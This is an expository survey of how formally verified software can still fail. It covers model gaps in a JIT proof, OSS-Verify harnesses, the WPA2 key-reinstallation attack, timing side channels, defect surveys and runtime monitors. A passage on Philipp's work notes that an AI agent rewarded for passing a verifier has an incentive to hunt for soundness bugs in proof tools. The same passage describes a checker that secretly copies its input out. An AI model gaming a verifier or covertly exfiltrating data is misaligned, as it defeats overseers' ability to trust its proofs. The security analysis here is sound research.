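In the repaired model, every byte the program writes counts as dirty until a cache flush succeeds, and a process that fetches an instruction from a dirty byte gets stuck. The compiler proof then failed, as the reviewing agent had predicted. The C code requested a flush but did not check whether it succeeded, so the engine could run outdated instructions if Linux rejected the request. The code now checks the result and abandons the compilation if the flush fails. Raising the address limit to 2⁵⁶ broke the proofs of the start-up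 code and the code that requests memory. The engine now exits if its initial stack or arguments lie at or above 2⁴⁷, and returns any memory it receives above that address.

The reviewer found what was missing, and the proof then showed which code depended on it. Ebner attributes the original gaps to a shared assumption, since the same agent wrote both the proofs and the model of the Linux process. A reviewer with different habits is a sensible precaution, but two successes don't show how many omissions such a reviewer would miss.

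The repaired RISC-V model still limits addresses to 2⁵⁶ and assumes a single thread with no signals or interrupts. The version for x86-64, the architecture of most desktop computers, keeps memory below 2⁴⁷ − 4096, following the Linux default. The compiled program contains the new checks for higher addresses, but the proof doesn't cover cases where Linux grants one. It also assumes that a register controlling floating-point arithmetic keeps its default setting. In both versions, writing the wrong data to a permitted place doesn't count as a crash.

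A theorem about every permitted starting state would be true but worthless if no state met all the conditions. Ebner showed that some state meets the conditions on the registers, but has not constructed a complete starting state for the actual program. The engine runs on real machines, so real starting states exist, but the model may not permit them.

### A second read that the proof did not cover

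OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the company Theorem, applied AI-written proofs to existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of functions that other programs call). The project avoided writing specifications by reusing the *fuzz harnesses* that many open-source projects already had. These short test programs pass random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes.

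*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a test into a theorem. The method compiles the library and harness into one RISC-V program, with extra checks that make invalid memory accesses crash. Anthropic's model Claude then writes a proof that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, whatever the modelled operating system replies and wherever it places memory. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checks the proof. The project did this for 239 harnesses.

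The work also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version. Some proofs also establish more than the absence of crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and fails when the result differs from the original, a proof that it never fails shows that decompression always restores the original data.

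What the model lacked, in many cases, was other ways of using the library. A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the proof covers only that sequence. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote for the purpose. Its functions open a stream of data, read part of it and close it. Let cap be the length of the stream, pos the current position and len the number of bytes requested. A read should copy

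min(len, cap − pos)

bytes, so that it never goes past the end. The faulty function copies min(len, cap) instead. The two agree when pos is zero, and the harness reads only once, from the start of the stream. The proof that this harness never crashes is therefore correct. But a program may also read a 64-byte stream in two parts:

| Read | Position | Bytes requested | Bytes left | Bytes copied | Bytes past the end |
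|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 40 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 40 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 16 |

Raising the input limit from 64 MB to 64 GB would not reveal this fault, because the harness would still read only once. A higher limit allows larger inputs, but it does not add the missing event, a second read, to the verified program.

Lim and colleagues, who have long worked on fuzzing, knew that harnesses exercise only part of a library, so they examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. The harnesses used 22.1% of the available functions on average, with 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

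They propose replacing each fuzz harness with a *verification harness*, which treats the input bytes as instructions for a sequence of calls. In the example, one pair of bytes might mean "open a stream", and the next "read 40 bytes". The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. The harness can make the two 40-byte reads, so the theorem that it never crashes is false, and trying to prove it should expose the bug. Once the function is fixed, the proof needs an invariant, pos ≤ cap, that holds after any number of permitted calls.

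AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The new harnesses use 89.3% of the functions on average and enforce 234 rules about the order of calls. Running them as ordinary tests revealed new bugs. Lim and colleagues have not proved the harnesses free of crashes, which is harder because the library's state persists from one call to the next. They have published the harnesses as challenges for others.

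The proof is meant to cover every well-behaved program that uses the library, but even the sample harness leaves some out. It takes each length from a single byte, so no stream can exceed 255 bytes. It requests at most 63 bytes at a time, although the rules permit 64 and the original harness requested 64. It also allows only one open stream, although Lim and colleagues write elsewhere that several may be open at once. The sample harness would therefore miss a fault that appears only when two streams are open, as the original harness missed the second read.

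The processor and operating system also limit what the OSS-Verify proofs cover. The security researcher Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most also use glibc, a larger standard library than the one in the proofs. One text-comparison routine takes 14 instructions in the smaller library on RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selected on the x86 processor Leip used.

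One team proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc, but had to assume that the processor matches the one in their test machine, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, as long as every run that reaches the main part ends as specified. The proof covers a more common kind of computer than the SafeJIT proof does, but it excludes refusals of memory, which the SafeJIT proof allows.

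### Installing a Wi-Fi key twice

The proofs in the first two cases were completed in 2026, and nobody has reported an attack that used their gaps. The proof for WPA2, the security protocol most Wi-Fi networks used for more than a decade, had been public for twelve years when researchers demonstrated an attack that its model did not cover.

A WPA2 connection starts with a four-message handshake. The client, such as a phone, and the access point already share a secret. They exchange fresh random numbers, use them to compute a session key, and confirm that their keys match. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the session key stays secret and that each side is communicating with the partner it expects.

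The model contained no event for installing the key. On a real device, installation hands the key to the part that encrypts data and resets a counter that numbers the packets. The device uses the key and the packet number to compute a stream of bits k, and combines it with the message m by exclusive-or, written ⊕. If the same packet number occurs twice under the same key, the device uses the same k for both messages:

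(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The stream k cancels out. An eavesdropper who can guess one message can then compute the other without knowing the key.

Vanhoef and Piessens found the gap by examining the standard and real devices, and described it in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). The standard lets an access point repeat a handshake message if it receives no reply. Clients that received the repeated message installed the same key again and reset the counter, and an attacker could trigger this deliberately. The proof did not cover the resulting harm. Both proved properties still held, since the attacker neither learned the session key nor impersonated anyone in the handshake.

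The first repair was a rule that a device must not reinstall a key it is already using. It came without a proof, and a year later Vanhoef and Piessens got around it in *Release the Kraken* (2018). Their new attack targeted the group key, which all clients on a network share for broadcasts. A client can receive this key through an ordinary key update or when it wakes from a power-saving mode. The repair addressed reinstallation within one of these mechanisms but not the interaction between them, so a check against a single remembered key could fail to recognize an older key that arrived by the other route.

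In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built a much richer model. It includes the handshake, group-key updates, the power-saving mode and the encryption of data with packet counters, and it lets the attacker exploit a repeated number. The model is detailed enough to reproduce the 2017 attacks, and they used it to prove that the patched design prevents them.

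Reproducing a known attack is useful evidence because the 2005 model would have failed that test, but it checks only for omissions somebody has already discovered. The 2020 proof covers the design of WPA2, not the code in any particular device, and it assumes ideal cryptography except for the weaknesses the model includes. In *Fragment and Forge* (2021), Vanhoef reported further flaws in how the Wi-Fi standard splits large packets and combines small ones. Cremers and colleagues did not set out to model either operation.

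### What a processor can reveal about a secret

The Wi-Fi model gained new events after each attack. Models used to prove that cryptographic code does not leak its key through timing have been extended in the same way for longer. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of its key is 1, anyone who can measure its running time learns something about the key.

Programmers avoid timing leaks by writing *constant-time* code, in which secrets never affect which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Secrets must also stay out of instructions whose duration depends on their inputs. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) names HACL* and EverCrypt as libraries whose developers have proved that the code follows these rules.

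The reasoning has two parts. Let p be the public data and s the secret data. Let L(p, s) be the sequence of events the processor may reveal, such as branches and addresses, and T(p, s) the timing an observer sees. A proof about the software shows that the revealed events do not depend on the secret, so

L(p, s) = g(p)

for some function g. A premise about the hardware is that timing depends only on public data and the revealed events:

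T(p, s) = f(p, L(p, s)).

Combining them gives T(p, s) = f(p, g(p)), where s no longer appears. For years, researchers proved the first equation and assumed the second.

The HACL* proofs assume that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, but on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors the time depends on their values.

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, exposed a gap in models of how processors execute code. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and executing them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches and can depend on secrets. A model in which instructions run one after another has no event for an instruction that the processor starts and then discards. Proofs of constant-time code in such a model remained valid, but the timing of real processors also depended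 on events the model could not express.

Another gap involved *data-dependent prefetching*. Some processors save time by looking for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetching the data at those addresses in advance. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the prefetcher may. In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues used this behaviour in Apple processors to recover keys from four cryptographic programs written in the constant-time style. To cover it, L would have to include values stored in memory even if the program never uses them as addresses.

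Power consumption also depends on the data a processor handles, and many processors adjust their clock speed to stay within a power limit. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* (2022) that a program can therefore take the same number of clock cycles for two different secrets but a different number of seconds. The difference can be large enough to measure over a network, without a probe attached to the chip.

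### Proving the hardware's side of the contract

Researchers responded by stating the hardware premise as a *hardware-software contract*, a list of the events that may influence timing. Programmers must keep secrets out of those events, and chip designers must ensure nothing else affects timing. Automatic tools had already checked some processor designs against such contracts, but Lau and colleagues point out that these checks assumed the processors computed correctly.

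Their own proof shows that a small RISC processor with speculative execution computes correctly and has no timing leaks. It relies mainly on an imaginary second processor, the shadow core, which has the same control logic as the real one but dummy values in place of secret data. The shadow core receives only the events that the contract allows the hardware to reveal. For instance, if the contract permits the outcome of a branch to affect timing, the shadow core receives that outcome but not the numbers that decided it. The proof shows that both cores have the same timing in every clock cycle. Since the shadow core never has the secrets, the real core's timing can depend on them only through the events the contract allows.

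This covers more than a list of known leaks would. A designer doesn't have to know every way a secret might affect timing, because any unlisted one within the circuit would make the two cores differ and the proof fail. The contract can still permit some variation. For example, the multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, as long as the contract lists that fact as revealed.

The proof exposed an omission in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, such as a signal from an external device, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register. If a program had written a secret there, the jump could reveal it. The first contract listed branches, memory addresses and zeros in multiplications, but not writes to this register or to another that controls interrupts. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they added writes to both registers. An earlier proof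 about constant-time RISC-V software had missed the same leak because it did not include a circuit.

SafeJIT's proof did not reveal what its model left out about the instruction cache. That model, which described the processor and operating system, was the lowest level in the proof, so there was nothing more detailed to check it against. The processor's contract was checked against a complete circuit, and its proof failed when an event that mattered in the circuit was missing from the contract. Adding a lower level can therefore reveal what a higher one lacks, but the new lowest level has nothing below it to be checked against.

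Lau and colleagues also combined their result with an automatic analysis of a compiled Salsa20 encryption program. The resulting theorem is that the circuit's timing while running this program doesn't depend on the secrets. The contract is only a step in the proof, so a mistake in it could make the proof fail but not make the theorem false.

The proof still assumes a circuit with a single hardware thread and fixed instruction memory. The researchers also trust a 200-line program that translates the circuit into a standard hardware language, and a model of main memory in which response time may depend on the addresses requested but not on the data stored there. A data-dependent prefetcher in the memory system would violate that last assumption. The proof doesn't cover power consumption or timing within a clock cycle. Because it measures time in cycles, it also doesn't cover a processor that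 changes its clock speed in response to secret data.

### Does the list of leaks ever become complete?

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of if the circuit and the kind of observation are fixed. The circuit's description specifies every component and what happens in each cycle, so the shadow-core proof covers all the ways these components can affect cycle-by-cycle timing. A new attack that used only those components and observed only that timing would contradict the theorem.

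No such argument covers every observation of a physical chip. Changes in clock speed became relevant when researchers began to measure seconds instead of cycles. An observer with a probe can also measure power or radiation directly. Each kind of observation needs its own model, and no theorem lists all the physically possible observations. A long period without new attacks would be weak evidence that we knew every kind, since nobody might have looked for the others.

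Designers also cannot solve the problem by adding everything to the contract. A longer list L is easier for hardware to comply with, but it makes it harder for programmers to keep secrets out of L. If L included every value in memory, no program could store a key there safely. The widest contract is again the top element, which permits any hardware, but no program that uses a secret could comply with it.

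Some leaks have to be removed from the hardware instead of added to the contract. On Apple's M3 processor, for instance, a program can use a setting to turn off the data-dependent prefetcher before handling a key. The contract can then leave out values in memory, provided the setting works as intended and no other part of the chip reveals them.

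## Surveys of defects in formally verified software

Leaving the instruction cache or key installation out of a model can undermine a correct proof, but individual cases don't show how often this happens. Some researchers have searched verified software for defects of every kind, and most of those they found had simpler causes than events the model couldn't express.

Suppose a cart with verified control software has an accident. The fault may belong to any of four classes:

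- Nobody proved the faulty code. The proof might cover the controller but not the program that reads the distance sensor.
- The specification is wrong. The proof might show that the cart stops within 11 m when the wall is 10 m away.
- The proof tool has a fault and accepted an invalid proof.
- The model's vocabulary has no term for what happened, as with the falling crate.

"Specification" here includes the model's numbers and rules as well as the requirement, so a braking bound that is too optimistic counts as a wrong specification.

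### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep shared data consistent even when some of them crash or messages get lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, looked for bugs known from similar systems, and ran the servers while a test program duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

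Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the *shim layer*, which connects the proved code to the network and the operating system. For example, Verdi's shim erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues switched off IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known this and that their specification did not require the program to carry out each request exactly once. The other three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst made IronFleet's build program report success for any program if the prover crashed.

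None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the difficult algorithms that keep the servers consistent. Of the 555 bugs reported in one year for four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs prevented them.

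One shim-layer bug involved stack memory, which the model used in the proof could not express. A Verdi server had missed more than 500,000 requests, and another server tried to list them using a function generated from verified code. The function calls itself once per missing request, and each call uses stack memory, so the second server ran out and crashed.

Other bugs are harder to classify. Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat packets. The bug could be blamed on the unproved shim, for failing to resend lost packets and discard repeated ones, or on the model, for leaving out loss and repetition. The developers suggested both kinds of repair, including packet acknowledgements and a model that allows packets to arrive out of order.

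### Random programs for a verified compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with a single correct result. Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, 281 of them in the open-source compilers GCC and LLVM.

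One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its output behaves as the C program should. Six bugs in its unproved front end, the part that reads the C program, made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves stack memory stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model set no such limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it. The model had a term for the amount and lacked only the limit, so this was a wrong specification.

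Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimizing stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, despite using about six years of processor time.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) describe later CompCert bugs, many of them in unproved code that expands or prints processor instructions. They also report a limit on what can be expressed in the model used by a CompCert variant for the Kalray KVX processor. According to the manual, a certain kind of memory read returns 0 if the address is invalid. In the model, an address is invalid if it lies outside the memory blocks the program has reserved. The processor checks only whole *pages* of memory, which can extend past the end of a block, so the read may return whatever is stored there. An optimization that relied on the 0 could have passed the proof and failed on the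 chip.

The developers changed the rule so that an invalid read may return any value. This covers every value that a page could contain, so they did not have to add pages to the model. Over-approximation works here as its defenders intend, but someone first had to notice that returning 0 was wrong.

### The dispute over libcrux

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified cryptographic libraries developed by the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit counter that could wrap around to zero and make hpke-rs reuse a number meant to be unique, the same danger as in the Wi-Fi attack.

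Three of the four faults inside the verified part were wrong specifications. One concerned ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Its decompression step takes a d-bit number y and rounds 3329y/2^d to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

The specification added 1664 for every d. That is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329, but with d = 1 it made zero decompress to 832 instead of 0. The code that users run had the right formula. The proof did not expose the mismatch because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant file unchecked, according to *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software. The default settings also hid the fourth fault, a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers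 fit into one bit.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied to an early version of the paper in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He writes that over the past decade bugs have repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code "while large verified components have remained bug-free". His main example is the older library HACL*, which has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unproved stubs. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code as well. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, which have about 1% as many lines. Bhargavan added that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company published the three ML-KEM faults the same day.

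Both sides sell security services and have an interest in the outcome, but their findings are largely compatible. The running ML-KEM code was correct where its specifications were wrong, so those two examples do not contradict Bhargavan's claim about the code. However, neither a proof that no computer checked nor a comparison with the wrong formula is evidence that the code is correct, and the long record of HACL* supports his claim better than these examples do.

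In *The Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, later reported a vocabulary gap in hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. If a sum is too large for its variable, a test build of a Rust program stops with an error, while a release build by default continues with a wrong number. According to the paper, the translated model contains only the error. The example was written as a demonstration and is not among the thirteen vulnerabilities. It goes wrong only if another part of the program breaks the function's stated conditions.

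### Faults in specifications and proof tools

An independent reviewer can find errors that the developers' own checks miss. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, along with the programs' specifications and proofs. One specification, for an intermediate language used by the Rust verifier Verus, failed four of six reviews by separate agents, although the tool built on it reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed an input that two parts of the system interpreted differently, and the system certified a false result. The project's reviews also found errors in the published SMT-LIB standard, which defines the solvers' input language. One definition has a misplaced parenthesis, and another, taken literally, gives different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs.

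One specification error can also conceal another. To save effort, a proof about one function often replaces the functions it calls with simplified stand-ins. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found that a faulty stand-in had concealed a specification error in verified C code from Amazon.

Proof tools also fail, and Philipp reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel fault that let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones. According to an account in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, revealed the fault. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that a compiler developer would exploit one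 by accident. Philipp is less reassured about AI agents, because an agent rewarded for passing a verifier has a reason to look for such bugs.

Philipp also describes a harmful program that even a faultless tool would accept. His theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the certified claim is true. A checker that secretly copied its input to another output channel would still satisfy the theorem. Philipp did not build such a checker, and he concludes that only a review of the specification could prevent one.

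### Sorting the defects

The table sorts the defects from the three surveys. It includes only the eight CompCert bugs described above from Yang and colleagues, and omits a few crashes whose causes they do not give. It counts the unchecked lemma in libcrux as a tool fault because the settings allowed the build to accept it.

| Survey | Unproved code | Wrong specification | Proof tool | Outside the vocabulary | Total |
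|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert only | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Kobeissi | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| All three | 25 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 37 |

About two thirds of the defects were in unproved code, and only one clearly involved an event the model could not express. If Chapar's lost and repeated packets count as such events, the number rises to three. An engineer looking for faults in a verified system should therefore start with the unproved code around it and then read the specification. The gaps found in SafeJIT and OSS-Verify suggest also leaving some time to check the model.

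### What the surveys could not count

These figures cannot show how common vocabulary gaps are, because each survey was better at finding other faults. Csmith compares the outputs of programs, so it cannot detect a compiler that leaks a secret through timing. The 2011 version also generated no programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system and hardware from their study, and took many of their hypotheses from bugs that others had reported.

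A project can also report no new defects because it set out to prove only certain properties. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, only smaller faults such as incorrect safety comments. This is encouraging, but the proofs covered only selected kinds of undefined behaviour. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. The proofs show that the code computes correct results, while SymCrypt relies on separate tests of the compiled programs to detect timing leaks.

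Surveys can misstate the proportions of different faults if reviewers find some kinds more often than others. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose a system has ten ordinary faults and ten involving events its model cannot express, and reviewers find 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. They would report eight faults of the first kind and one of the second, so the second kind would appear to make up 11% of the faults when its true share is half.

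Reviewers can use a list of verified files to find unproved code, compare a specification with the published standard, and check a proof with a second tool. They have no comparable reference for finding events that the model cannot express. Philipp tested his safeguards by planting known kinds of defect and acknowledges that this "cannot find attacks that nobody thought of".

A gap in a model usually enters the statistics only after an attack or accident has revealed it. A 2016 survey of verified protocols would probably have recorded no defect in the WPA2 proof, because the attack on WPA2 came a year later.

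## Checking a proof's model against a running system

Vanhoef and Piessens found the gap in the WPA2 proof by looking at real devices. Engineers who build physical machines routinely compare measurements with what their model permits, both in recorded test runs before release and while the machine is working. This comparison can reveal an event that nobody described only if the event changes something they measure.

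### Widening a model until it fits the recordings

A model is *reachset-conformant* to a physical system if its reachable outputs (measured quantities such as speed) include every output the system can produce, from any permitted starting state and under any sequence of commands. If a proof shows that such a model has no unsafe outputs, then the system has none either. Conformance would show that the cart model permits everything the real cart can do, which the cart proof does not show.

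Engineers can't test every starting state and every command, so in practice they require only that the model enclose the runs they have recorded. To build such a model, Lützow and colleagues choose equations that predict a single outcome and add a disturbance wherever the equations may be wrong. They then calculate the disturbance bounds that make the predicted reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded output.

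Suppose the equations predict that the cart slows by 7 m/s², and five test runs give values between 6.2 and 7.6. The disturbance then has to be at least 0.8 m/s² in either direction, so the model includes braking as weak as 6.2 m/s². With a delay of 0.1 s, the longest stopping distance is 9.06 m and the proof works. If a sixth run on a damp floor gives 5.4 m/s², the disturbance grows to 1.6 m/s² and the stopping distance to 10.26 m, and the engineer learns before any collision that the cart can hit the wall.

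Lützow and colleagues applied the procedure to a car brake on a test bench. In each of eight tests, the bench spun the disc at the equivalent of 100 km/h, set a target pressure of 54 bar, and recorded the actual pressure and the braking torque for 1.5 s. The tests differed in temperature and surface condition. In one, the researchers sprayed water on the brake as it worked, and in another they used a disc that had rusted in storage for several days. They calibrated six disturbance bounds on six of the tests, and the resulting sets also enclosed the measurements from the two held-out tests.

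The model has a variable for friction but none for water, rust or temperature, yet one set of bounds enclosed all eight tests. This supports the argument that an over-approximation can cover causes missing from the model if it bounds their effects. However, the two held-back tests were both dry, at temperatures that also occurred in the calibration tests, so neither checked the model under a new kind of condition.

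A theorem gives the chance that the model will enclose a further test. If engineers calibrate p bounds on n tests, the expected probability is at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

With six bounds and six tests, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even if the experiment meets all the theorem's conditions. Reaching 99% with six bounds would take 599 tests. The old and new tests must also be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order, so the new test could equally have been one of the recorded ones. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would take many more tests, with varied commands. All eight tests used the same pressure command, disc and pads, so the guarantee does not cover a light touch on the pedal or a new set of pads.

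A small software change took the brake outside its model. The researchers doubled one gain in the software that controls the pressure and ran a ninth test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. They enlarged two of the six bounds so that the new set enclosed the ninth test. For a change that nobody has measured, they suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which they say carries no statistical guarantee.

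Their main theorem is that if each part of a machine has a conformant model, connecting the models in the same way as the parts gives a conformant model of the whole machine. The parts may be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The probability of a miss for the whole machine is at most the sum of the probabilities for its parts, so nobody has to test the assembled machine to bound it.

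The theorem covers any system described by a block diagram that shows every connection. In the brake's diagram, a hydraulic unit passes pressure to the disc and pads. If heat from the disc changed the fluid's behaviour, that influence would travel in the opposite direction, along a connection missing from the diagram. Accurate separate tests of the two parts could still miss this effect. The statistical version excludes this case by requiring each part's tests to be exchangeable with what the part will undergo inside the machine, which is hard to know before the machine is assembled.

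Conformance also covers only the outputs someone chose to record. If the crate falls off the cart during a run, the recorded distance and speed may still fit the model.

### Monitors that check each step

Tests before release cannot detect a floor that becomes oily a year later, so engineers can also build a *monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether the model allows the observed behaviour. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives such monitors from the model used in the safety proof and proves them correct.

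The paper's example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank contains x litres and has a capacity of m litres. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds, and a negative f drains the tank. The controller may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot overflow before the next decision.

Suppose a tank has room for 10 litres and holds 8, and its controller runs every 4 seconds. The greatest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second, which would bring the level to exactly 10 by the next run. A *controller monitor* checks each command against this limit and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one. A *model monitor* compares consecutive measurements to check that, after t seconds at inflow f, the level has changed from x to x + ft. If the tank is losing 0.1 litres per second through a crack, the level reaches 9.6 instead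 of 10, and the model monitor raises an alarm even though the model has no term for cracks. If somebody has poisoned the tank's contents, the level is as expected and the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor has to allow some slack around the expected level because the equation leaves out small effects in the pipes. A crack that lowers the level by less than this slack also goes undetected.

Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the safety requirement itself would be useless, because the tank has already overflowed by the time the level exceeds m. A model monitor can also be too late, because it reacts only after a deviation has happened. They therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which determines before each command whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe by the next check. The limit has to be assumed because, they write, no safety guarantee is possible if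 the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended this chain of proofs down to the program that runs on a robot. The remaining question is whether the model matches the robot's physical surroundings, which verified monitors check while the robot moves.

Monitoring with a *bounding model* has a different purpose, which is to work out what could have happened between measurements. Suppose a log records a cart 6 m from a wall at two moments one second apart. If the cart can move at up to 10 m/s in either direction, it can have come at most 5 m closer before returning, so it never touched the wall. If the measurements are two seconds apart, it may have touched the wall. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) applies this reasoning to two vehicles that drive close together and report their positions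 every 10 s. The bounding model rules out a collision in the first interval but not in the second.

An alarm from this method may be false, because the bounding model may permit a collision that the vehicles could not have had. The absence of an alarm proves that the vehicles were safe if the bounding model permits everything they can do. In *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, Ghosh and André (2024) note that ModelPlex checks during operation whether the system complies with its model, while their own method and that of Waga and colleagues assume that it does. They add that if the model allowed any motion between measurements, the verdict would always be "potentially unsafe", which is again the top element.

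### An alarm on an oily floor

An alarm helps only if there is still something safe to do. The cart is travelling at 10 m/s when it signals its brakes 10 m from the wall, on oil that cuts the braking from 6 to 3 m/s². The brakes take hold 0.1 s later, when the cart is 9 m away. From then on, its speed exceeds the model's maximum by an amount that grows by 3 m/s each second.

The speed sensor may be wrong by 0.3 m/s either way. To avoid false alarms, the monitor reacts only when a reading is more than 0.3 m/s too high, so it is certain to react only once the true excess has passed 0.6 m/s. That takes about 0.2 s. By then the cart has moved another 1.94 m and is travelling at 9.4 m/s, with 7.1 m left. To stop on the oil it needs

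9.4²/(2 × 3) = 14.7 m.

The alarm is correct, but the cart still hits the wall. A better sensor would not have prevented the crash, because even if the monitor had detected the oil the instant the brakes took hold, the cart would have needed 16.7 m to stop and had only 9 m left. The fallback was to brake, which the cart was already doing. Preventing the crash would have required a second brake that works on oil, or a braking point chosen for weaker brakes, which means a wider disturbance bound in the original proof.

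The monitor would also detect a moving gate or a controller restart, since both disturb the relation between distance, speed and time. It would not detect the falling crate without a sensor that monitors the load.

### Wide enough to fit, narrow enough to prove

An engineer can make alarms rarer by widening the model, but a wider model is harder to prove safe. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe both extremes in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). A model that assumes a noiseless sensor is easier to verify, but the real sensor violates that assumption almost constantly, so the monitor keeps raising alarms. A model with enough parameters to explain nearly everything the system does may be too much for the verification program to handle. The team started with simple models of two benchmark systems, a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater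 vehicle, and extended the models step by step for as long as verification still succeeded.

Their monitors estimate the probability that each assumption of the proof holds, and a formula combines these estimates into a single confidence level for the proof. In both case studies, the combined estimate was more useful than the separate monitors for predicting safety violations. However, the theory assumes that the real system and the model have the same state variables. For the cart, this excludes the crate before any monitor runs.

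Estimating the disturbance during operation can also ease the trade-off, because the model can then be narrow in calm conditions and wide in rough ones. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, did this for a robotic boat exposed to currents and failing actuators. Ten times a second, a program estimated the disturbance from recent measurements and recalculated the positions the boat could reach, so nobody had to state in advance how large the disturbance might be.

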